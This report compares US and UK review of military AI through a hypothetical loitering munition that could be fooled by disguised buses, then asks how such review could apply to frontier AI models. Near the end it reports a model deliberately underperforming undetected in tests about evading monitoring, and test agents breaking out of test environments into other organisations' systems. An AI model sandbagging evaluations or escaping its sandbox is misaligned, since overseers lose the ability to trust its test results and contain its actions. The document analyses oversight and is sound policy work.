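
Other defences try to find a crafted patch and remove it from the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that two of these eliminated the printed patch in physical tests. A third, PAD, did well on image files but worse in the physical tests because it often mistook people for patches. Testers therefore also have to check what a defence does to ordinary scenes.

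Success against a known attack is weak evidence that a detector will resist a new one. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports a perfect score on recorded videos of people wearing two kinds of clothing made to fool detectors. The clothing's designers had targeted detectors without that defence and had no chance to adapt the clothing to it. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences. Both papers concern people, so their rates don't carry over to vehicles.

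A second sensor has a similar weakness. An enemy who learned how the example munition's recogniser and laser length check worked could look for civilian vehicles that would pass both. The two checks would then no longer fail independently.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). One attraction is that a drone with machine vision may be able to finish its attack despite jamming. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026), a Ukrainian article on AI guidance during a drone's final approach, discusses this advantage and whether dummy targets can mislead such guidance.

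*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted, readable object-recognition software in the remains of a Russian drone that killed three people. The investigators belong to one side in the war, but if their account is right, this is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects. It does not by itself establish that the drone chose its target, because the example munition would carry the same recogniser in mode A as in mode B.

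Some drones use machine vision to navigate rather than to recognise targets. Russia's Geran attack drones can find their way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser interviewed for *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). A decoy tank would have no obvious effect on this kind of navigation.

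There is better evidence for decoys that deceive radars. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones that carry a special lens to make them look like armed drones on radar. According to media reports, they made up half of the drones in some attacks. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. An enemy could gain a similar cost advantage by using old vehicles and plywood to attract loitering munitions.

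However, these drones don't show that decoys fool learned recognisers. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and founded a company that develops decoys, says the effect of decoys on automated classifiers is a proposal, "not an observed result". He also points out that a system trained on confirmed examples could learn to identify a known fake.

Russian forces have also tried "zebra" camouflage to confuse Ukrainian drones. Chapple, in *Камуфляж «зебри»* ("Zebra Camouflage"), quotes the view that a pattern missing from a drone's database would make the drone less effective. That is plausible given the TNO results, but the use of the paint shows only that Russian forces hoped it would work. An army that had measured how often such tricks worked would have good reason to keep the figures secret.

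### Which rules cover deception

The directive covers deception most directly. The Department of Defense requires the services to design weapons with AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". This requirement applies to both modes of the example munition. Tests must also provide confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

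The word "practicable" sensibly excludes disguises that the enemy wouldn't find worthwhile. But the directive doesn't define spoofing or adversarial attacks, or specify how many disguises testers must try. A program could therefore claim to have tested enemy countermeasures after a brief trial with only camouflage nets. Because an adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing what fails, a faithful test would let a team playing the enemy improve its disguises over several rounds.

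Before formal development, the senior officials check that test plans include "possible adversary actions", and before fielding they check that the tests assessed performance under such actions. They don't have to verify resistance to spoofing separately, so they could approve mode B after tests with jamming and camouflaged tanks, even if none of them included a disguised civilian vehicle.

Responsibility within the Pentagon is also divided. The under secretary for research oversees standards for developmental testing, and the operational testing office evaluates the weapons it oversees against enemy action. The AI office monitors AI and cybersecurity in autonomous weapons. Any of them could raise the problem of disguised buses, but the directive makes no single office responsible for finding such tricks.

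MIL-STD-882E assesses safety by considering possible mishaps and their probability. This works for a battery, because its chance of overheating doesn't depend on what engineers learn about it. But an enemy who learns that a disguise works will use it more often. Safety engineers can list a disguised bus as a hazard, but the standard's methods don't include an opponent who looks for the worst case. In 2003, a British jet happened to match the Patriot air defense system's criteria for a missile, and an enemy could try to create such a match on purpose.

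A program could even argue that the result was not a mishap, because an enemy who disguised a bus in the hope that US forces would attack it intended the passengers to die. It is more sensible to treat the deaths as unintentional because US forces did not intend them, but the possibility of this argument adds to the existing doubt about whether attacks on the wrong target count as mishaps.

Cybersecurity rules protect the munition's computer, data and communications from unauthorised access. The Department of Defense requires repeated tests of whether a weapon can survive "in contested cyberspace". But someone can paint a bus to deceive the recogniser without breaking into any of these systems. The camera still works and the picture is genuine, so every security check can pass while the recogniser gives the wrong answer.

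Cybersecurity still helps indirectly. It can stop an enemy from altering the training pictures or stealing the recogniser to practise against. Protection against tampering matters too, because an enemy can recover a munition that fails to explode and may be able to read its software, as the Russian wreckage showed. But attacks transferred between detectors in Fang and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that secrecy alone would not be enough.

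The Pentagon could interpret its existing rules more broadly. The Systems Engineering Research Center says the Pentagon's approach of reading safety requirements "through an AI lens" also covers cybersecurity. A security team might therefore treat what the camera sees as a way to attack the weapon, but without an explicit instruction, another team could reasonably test only the computer and its connections.

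### A bus disguised as a tank

Suppose that in testing the recogniser marks six of 3,000 ordinary buses, or one in 500, as armoured vehicles. The munition obtains its approvals and enters service. A few months later, the enemy fits dummy turrets and netting to some buses to draw munitions away from its tanks, and some of those buses still carry passengers. The recogniser marks half of the disguised buses as armoured vehicles.

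If 20 of the 200 buses in an area have the disguise, the recogniser would mark about ten of them and probably none of the other 180. The overall error rate would be about 5%, or 26 times the rate in testing. The original test result would still be correct for ordinary buses.

The table shows what each reviewer would probably have seen before fielding.

| Reviewer | Evidence | Would it reveal the problem? |
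|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | Hazard analysis and the error rate for ordinary buses | Only if they listed disguised civilian vehicles as a hazard and tested some |
| Cybersecurity testers | Attempts to enter or alter the munition's software and data | No |
| Operational testers | Flights against a force using countermeasures | Yes, if that force disguised buses as well as hiding tanks |
| Weapon safety board | Safety study, mainly on storage, carriage and launch | Probably not |
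| Lawyers | Intended use, expected traffic and test results | Only if the test report covered disguised vehicles |
| Senior officials | Test results and a description of possible enemy actions | Only if someone had tested this trick or they asked about it |

Operational testers would have the best chance of finding out whether the weapon can be deceived, because their tests are supposed to include an enemy. They could easily miss deceptions that endanger civilians if they thought of countermeasures only as ways to protect tanks. Program staff could reduce that risk by requiring the team that plays the enemy to try to cause attacks on civilian vehicles as well as prevent attacks on armour. The report for the senior officials could then give the error rate for the most effective disguise the team found, along with the team's time and budget. That would be more useful than an average error rate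 over all vehicles, although a real enemy might have more time.

Commanders would have to deal with any disguise that the testers missed. Their training on the weapon's limits must cover those caused by enemy actions. If intelligence reports mentioned buses with dummy turrets, a commander could keep mode B away from roads, or use mode A and have operators inspect each target closely. Without such reports, the Army might not learn about the disguise until it saw photographs of a destroyed bus.

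## How does the United Kingdom assure military AI?

The United Kingdom applies one set of rules to nearly all its military AI. They are set out in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a Ministry of Defence-wide policy known as JSP (Joint Service Publication) 936. Whether a system goes to senior officials or ministers depends on how risky it is, not on whether it selects targets. The policy also requires security analysts to consider whether an enemy could make an AI give a wrong answer through "a misleading input", such as a bus disguised as a tank. It addresses this problem more directly than the American cybersecurity rules do.

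### What JSP 936 covers

Part 1 of JSP 936 sets the requirements, and Part 2 gives guidance on meeting them. The requirements apply to recognition software on surveillance systems, language models used in human resources, and tools that suggest courses of action to commanders. They exclude search engines, predictive text and office tools whose output carries little risk.

The US directive probably doesn't cover software that only suggests targets to planners, but JSP 936 does. This matters because 26 companies have won contracts to develop AI that supports the British Army's targeting decisions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*.

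JSP 936 does not list banned systems. The Ministry of Defence judges a system by how it works rather than what it does, and expects that designers can make most concepts acceptable. Designers must preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase that Human Rights Watch wants governments to adopt. The ministry takes this to mean human involvement suited to the context, which designers can provide in different ways.

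The requirements allow some flexibility. The cover note describes much of the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Projects that cannot meet a requirement can adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. However, the ministry must not adopt AI if problems in assuring it create too much risk.

### Responsibility and referral

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organisations had done so, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Every year, each organisation must send a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

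These officers make sure their organisations have suitable procedures, but they do not test or certify systems. The ministry describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". But when a system moves from development into use, the receiving organisation's officer must "understand and accept the risk of using the product". For a weapon with a recogniser, the officer would have to rely heavily on engineers' advice.

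Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the use.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organisation, which can delegate the decision |

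The rating measures the risk that would remain if all safeguards were "in place and working as intended". This is a serious weakness for machine learning, where the main uncertainty is often whether the safeguards work. A project could lower the example munition's rating by adding a laser length check before anyone had shown that the check worked in dust.

AI used to deliver physical force merits "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses. But such a project has to go to the ministry's AI policy unit only if its ethical risk is high enough to require top-level ownership. Read literally, this rule would let the Army approve a weapon by itself if it rated the weapon's ethical risk as moderate.

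Outsiders cannot check how projects choose their ratings. Part 2 contains the risk assessment toolkit, but it is unavailable to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams produced with the ministry's research laboratory. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes a library of past cases and the safeguards chosen for them. This library may also be closed to the public.

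### Safety cases, standards and duty holders

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the Army claimed that mode B, in which the munition chooses its own targets, was safe enough for open desert by day. It might support this with three smaller claims: the munition stays inside its square, the recogniser marks fewer than one in 500 civilian vehicles, and commanders can tell whether civilians are present. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as code analysis for the first and trials for the second. A reviewer could then see which claim had the weakest support and what would follow if it were false.

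Two defence standards govern most of this work. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and other programmable parts. Under JSP 936, engineers must look for hazards that AI introduces, including faults in training data, and report any new ones to the people managing the safety of the whole system. They must also include the safety risks specific to AI in the wider safety case. Where appropriate, they must show that the system complies with both standards.

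Defence Standard 00-055 addresses machine learning, whereas MIL-STD-882E still has no finished guidance on it. But JSP 936 has no equivalent of the American criticality index and its fixed lists of tasks. The Ministry of Defence instead requires confidence "commensurate with the reliance placed upon" the system, and leaves it to risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate.

Duty holders are named people who are personally responsible for the safety of activities that could endanger life. They range from the head of a service to the commander of a unit. The Ministry of Defence created the role after an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers.

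JSP 936 spreads responsibility for AI beyond the duty holder and the operator. Senior managers must identify who is responsible for each factor that affects the outcome, such as whether the training data is correct. If the munition hit a bus because its training images were badly labelled, investigators should be able to identify who was responsible for the labels.

### The example munition in the British process

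Suppose the British Army wants to buy the munition. Leaving out mode B would not exempt the project, because it must assess the effects on people in every mode. From the start, the project must identify its Responsible AI Senior Officer, take legal advice and carry out an ethical risk assessment that considers both civilians and the people the weapon targets. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review the weapon's legality.

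The project must then define the conditions in which the recogniser should work, such as open desert by day, and limit what the munition can do. These limits can be on place, time or function, so the 5 km square and 30-minute flight would both count.

The Ministry of Defence accepts that engineers often cannot trace a requirement to the inner workings of a learned system. The project must instead show that the training method and data together meet the requirement's intent. It must keep separate data for training, developers' tests and verification by another team. The tests must include realistic edge cases and show that the munition behaves safely outside its intended conditions, for instance by not attacking in snow.

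JSP 936 sets no maximum error rate, but it suggests that where AI replaces human decisions, a project may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. If operators in mode A attacked the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 flights, the Army could require mode B to do no worse. Testers would first have to measure the operators' error rate, then complete about 3,000 flights of mode B without a wrong attack.

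It is harder to predict who would approve mode B. Killing bus passengers would presumably count as a very serious harm, but the project could argue that its limits made this unlikely. Someone would also have to decide whether mode B fit the government's statement that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". JSP 936 doesn't settle whether a commander's choice of square and half-hour counts as meaningful human control. Mode B would probably be contentious enough to reach ministers, although the ministry's 2025 report says only that such cases "may" need their approval.

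If the munition came from the United States and had been approved there, the British officer responsible for AI would still have to be satisfied that it met UK policy. The project would also need a statement of AI ethics assurance.

### The two systems compared

| Point | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers extra scrutiny | A high ethical risk rating, with special attention to physical force and to novel or contentious uses | A weapon's ability to select and engage targets without an operator, unless it is exempt |
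| Who approves | The second permanent secretary, ministers, a defence-wide body or the service, depending on the rating | Three senior officials, named by office, before formal development and again before fielding |
| Who holds the risk | Risk owners and duty holders identified for each system; the receiving organisation's AI officer must also accept the risk of use | A program manager, portfolio executive or acquisition executive, depending on the risk level |
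| What evidence is written down | Ethical risk assessment, safety case, data history, operating limits and test results | Hazard records, software analysis, test results, legal reviews and papers for the senior approvals |
| What happens after a change | Tests of old and new behaviour, and a new ethical assessment if a material change could alter the risk | Further safety work on the changed function, but a new senior review only if the change is substantial and outside the earlier approval |

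US and UK requirements could differ greatly after a system is changed. If retraining on tanks under tarpaulins made the recogniser mistakenly mark more farm lorries, the US Army could argue that the original approval still applied. The British Army would have to test the recogniser on ordinary tanks and lorries as well as covered ones. The rise in errors should also prompt a new ethical risk assessment, because it changes the weapon's risk.

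The UK also requires projects to keep checking that a fielded system stays within its intended conditions and performs acceptably. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. These checks would be hard to carry out on a munition that destroys its camera when it attacks.

The British approach is better at finding danger in systems that the American definition leaves out. For example, a missile defence battery that uses AI would need an ethical risk assessment in Britain even if it were exempt from senior review in the United States.

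A safety case could also expose conflicts between separate reviews, because the lawyers' and planners' assumptions about where crews would use mode B should appear in the same argument. A competent, independent reviewer would still have to read the case critically.

Senior review of a weapon like mode B is harder to avoid under the American approach. Because the munition selects its own targets, the US Army cannot avoid that review by giving it a low risk rating. The American approving offices are also known in advance, whereas a British project's risk rating determines how senior its approver must be.

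The United States controls exceptions more tightly too. Only the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, and Congress must be notified. JSP 936 lets projects adapt requirements they cannot meet and doesn't require anyone to notify Parliament.

Britain could combine the strengths of both systems by adding one rule to JSP 936, requiring any weapon that selects and engages targets without an operator to go to the second permanent secretary, whatever the weapon's rating. The project would still have to produce the safety case and the other evidence.

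### Evidence of practice

Little public evidence shows how JSP 936 works for a particular weapon. *Laying the Groundwork* describes the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". It summarises the organisations' annual statements but does not report how many systems were referred, approved, changed or refused. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon, which is also true of the American senior review.

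The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) list the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among the organisations that were "frontrunners" in applying the draft policy. By October 2025, over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but all of their statements listed a shortage of suitably qualified people as the most significant challenge. The ministry also reported that turning its general policy into practical guidance for specific uses was "an ongoing task".

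The shortage also affects purchasing. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) says specialist judgment is needed to tell whether AI works as intended, and recommends equipping the ministry to be an "intelligent customer", a term the ministry also uses for its own goal. If the Army lacked people who could question a supplier's test data, the supplier could in effect write the safety case and decide which weaknesses to reveal.

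JSP 936 requires documents produced with AI to be labelled as such, and its own foreword is. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This is a small sign that even simple requirements lack central checks, but a missing label on a policy paper matters far less than an untested recogniser, and weapons projects have other checks.

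### Criticism and the ministry's position

Drone Wars UK, a group that researches and campaigns on military drones, calls the policy of "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians.

The ministry holds that the right form of involvement depends on a person's role and legal duties. Under JSP 936, each project must state where people exercise control and who is accountable in every agreed context of use. That answers part of the criticism, because a vague general phrase should lead to a specific written commitment for each weapon. But the public cannot judge commitments that the ministry keeps private. Cole's prediction about civilian deaths would need evidence from actual operations.

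Researchers at the defence think tank RUSI examined the Digital Targeting Web, a British project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. According to the UK Defence Journal, they singled out its principle that assurance, legal checks, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo". RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends balancing speed with strong legal and ethical safeguards. Good preparation can speed up a decision, but some checks are useful because they can stop an attack.

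The Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) says humans must "remain in the loop", but describes them as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". The ministry presumably meant that AI should support human decisions, since its accompanying example has operators validate the AI's recommendations. As written, the requirement suggests the reverse, an unfortunate mistake in a document meant to guide suppliers.

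Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and more transparency about implementation. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, so stronger enforcement and published results would probably add more than another general mandate.

Cole and Wilkinson also describe an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. The data could make recognisers much better at finding damaged or camouflaged vehicles. Under JSP 936, projects must document where the data came from and should check that it suits the intended use. Pictures from Ukrainian fields would not show how often the example munition mistakes buses for tanks in a desert.

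## Could this kind of review work for the most capable AI models?

A review like the Pentagon's could work for the most capable AI models if it were adapted. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, sometimes only after release, and most models reach the public without a government buyer checking them first. The review would need to be triggered while test results are still uncertain, and a law would need to let someone outside the company refuse approval.

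### The proposal

The directive requires extra approval for a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, unless the weapon is exempt. The equivalent rule for AI would specify a dangerous capability, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks without human help. If a model had that capability, the developer would need one approval to continue development and another to release the model.

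OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already has an internal rule of this kind, called the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model's cybersecurity capability is "Critical" if the model can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach this level, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

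*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a 30 November memo in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for a shared version of this rule, under which every company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold.

On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Under this law, the government could block a model's training or release, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

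The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is milder. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Massachusetts senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state's house has not passed it, and it will lapse if the chambers do not agree by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

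| Part of the review | Weapons under the directive | OpenAI's practice with Astra | 2026 legislative proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ability to select and engage targets without an operator | Critical cybersecurity capability | FRONTIER Act: the developer's size and how advanced its models are |
| Exemptions | Supervised defence and some non-lethal uses | None by purpose, but selected users get wider access for defensive work | FRONTIER Act: duties vary with the developer's size |
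| Before development | Three officials must approve | Stronger safeguards, and tests of the model's behaviour that can block internal use | Amodei: government power to block training |
| Before release | Three officials must approve | OpenAI must judge the safeguards sufficient | Amodei: outside audits and government power to block release |
| Approvers | Senior Pentagon officials, named by office | OpenAI itself | Amodei: the company decides, but the government can block it |
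| Waiver | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | No separate waiver needed, since OpenAI can change its own rules | None in the published summaries |
| After a change | New review if the change is substantial and outside the earlier approval | Updated tests and additions to the published safety report | FRONTIER Act: ongoing assessments |

### Capabilities that developers discover by testing

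A weapon's developers know early on whether it will choose its own targets, but nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new AI model will be at cyberattacks. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and confirmed the rating only after gathering more evidence.

How capable a model looks also depends on the test. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. But on harder problems involving real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A company that wanted to avoid a review could cite the Elite result.

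The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a more realistic test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI still thinks the result supports the Critical rating.

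A short test can miss a capability that works only occasionally. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's easier network test, in three of ten attempts. Suppose another model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It would have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and staying below the threshold. An attacker who made 100 attempts with the same model would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

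A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes a low score from a future model harder to trust, though it isn't evidence that Astra hid anything in its cyber tests, where it did well enough to get the highest rating.

Capabilities can also grow after release, when developers connect a model to new tools. On 29 September, 26 days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its safety report that covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing capabilities, but an always-on agent is a different product from a model that only answers questions. Under a rule like the directive's, releasing such an agent could count as a change of mission even if nobody had retrained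 the model.

Requiring approval when a developer cannot rule out the capability would therefore be safer than waiting for proof. OpenAI did something similar when it strengthened Astra's safeguards before it had finished measuring. But some harmless models would also go through the review, so the rule would need a quick way to clear them.

### The danger before release

The directive doesn't require senior approval for early experiments. That would be a bad rule to copy for AI models, some of which have already caused harm during testing. In 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations'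 systems.

Developers also use their strongest models internally for some time before release. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If approval were required only before release, a company could keep such a model unreleased and use it to build the next one without any outside check.

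The first approval should therefore come before a developer trains the model further, gives it access to real networks or uses it widely inside the company. At that point reviewers would have only early test results and the record of the previous model.

### Reviewers who work for the developer

The Pentagon's senior officials work for the buyer, whereas OpenAI, which would earn money from releasing Astra, itself decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". But the Pentagon also has an interest in approval, because it wants the weapons it reviews. And OpenAI's process did have visible effects. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, held back larger training runs for longer, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

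Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to more checks in a White House accord signed on 29 September. Under the accord, each company that develops frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. But the accord is voluntary. Mascellino reported that President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

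An auditor without the power to stop a release can only advise. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between bank regulators and the evaluators that Anthropic invites in, because the government backs bank regulators with serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection, since it would give the government the power to block a model, but Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

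The government would also need its own technical staff, or it would have to rely on the developer's tests. AISI's work suggests that a public body can test models well, but AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra 89 days after the model's release. By then OpenAI had a newer version, which AISI tested in the same study.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would give testers roughly that much time. However, it would delay only the use of a new model to develop the next one. The public could be using the model while the testers worked, unless the government blocked its release.

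### A model has no target list

Unlike the example munition, a general-purpose model has no fixed type of target and no 5 km square to stay inside. The same model can write a letter, repair a program or break into a network, so an approval would have to limit who can use it, with which tools and for what purposes.

OpenAI set limits of this kind for Astra. It planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work.

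These limits are harder to enforce than the munition's search area because they depend largely on what the model has learned to refuse and on other software that looks for misuse. In OpenAI's tests with requests meant to get around the rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed to refuse about one request in 12, although other safeguards might have caught those. OpenAI also expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

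Limits on access do little if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Users can retrain it to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall every copy. Reviewers should therefore judge such a release as if the model had no safeguards. AISI's tests with the safeguards off are the right kind of evidence for that decision, but they are much less useful for judging a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

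### Lessons from the weapons review

As with weapons, a sharp boundary would give developers a reason to stay just outside it. They could train a model to score just below the threshold, or divide an attack among several models that each score below it. A rule based on the developer's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, might miss a small company that customises a very powerful model.

Approval also needs firmer technical evidence than the directive requires. For a model, the law could require the developer to report how many attempts the testers made, how much they spent, which tools the model had and whether the safeguards were on. Cost matters because it indicates who could afford an attack. AISI put the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy at only $168.

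Outsiders can't judge whether a review works without some record of its decisions. OpenAI has published more about Astra's rating than the Pentagon has about any senior review, but the company chose what to publish. A law could require an annual count of models reviewed, approved, restricted and refused, with reasons that don't give away methods of attack.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

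This objection is reasonable against requiring audits and embedded evaluators for every developer, but much weaker against a review that only Critical models would need. A small company's model for sorting invoices would fall far below the threshold. The difficult case is a small company that adapts a Critical model for its own customers. Perhaps it could rely on the original approval and need a new one only if it changed the safeguards.

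When Sacks made a similar criticism in August, Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). That is a claim about intentions, and a better test would be how many companies a law covered and how much it cost the smallest of them.

Other critics think the companies' plans are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further than a federal law. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such a provision could prevent Massachusetts from requiring independent tests, depending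 on how broadly Congress wrote it.

### Reviewing hazards instead

The alternative is to copy MIL-STD-882E and base the amount of scrutiny on how much harm a particular use could do and what could stop it. The table applies the standard's categories to four uses of one capable model, on the assumption that an error in any of the first three could kill someone, for instance by shutting down a hospital's computers.

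| Use of the model | Protection against an accident | Control category | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing software on the hospital's network by itself | None | 1 | 1 |
| The same work, with a separate monitor that can stop it in time | One independent safeguard | 2 | 1 |
| Proposing changes that two engineers check independently | Two independent safeguards | 3 | 2 |
| Drafting the hospital's newsletter | None needed | 5 | 5 |

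A capability trigger would treat all four the same, because they use the same model. The hazard approach would skip the newsletter and focus on the agent that changes software. It would also cover a much weaker model with the same network access, because that model could do serious damage even if it couldn't carry out a sophisticated attack.

But this approach would require thousands of businesses to rate their own uses of AI, so Sacks's objection about small custom models applies more to it than to a capability trigger. Businesses, like weapons programs, would also have a reason to overstate how much protection they had.

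Hazard analysis also handles accidents better than deliberate misuse. OpenAI tries to guard against both people who use Astra for attacks and harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. Unauthorised actions by the model resemble mishaps, and engineers can ask what would detect and stop them. But MIL-STD-882E is poorly suited to dealing with a criminal who looks for gaps in the safeguards, just as it is with an enemy who disguises buses.

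### Using both

The two approaches would work better together. A model's capability would determine whether it needs approval from someone outside the company, and hazard analysis would determine what evidence that person sees and what the approval covers.

For a model like Astra, the outside review would begin when the developer could not rule out a Critical rating. The developer would submit its test results and a hazard analysis for each main kind of use. The reviewer might approve the model for general use with specified safeguards, allow its full cyber capabilities only for vetted defenders, and forbid the developer from publishing it for download. An always-on agent would need further approval unless the original approval covered it.

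A weaker model that ran a hospital's network would not need outside approval, but the hospital and its supplier would still have to do the safety work for index 1. The law could require this work only where an error could kill or seriously injure someone, to avoid burdening every business that uses AI.
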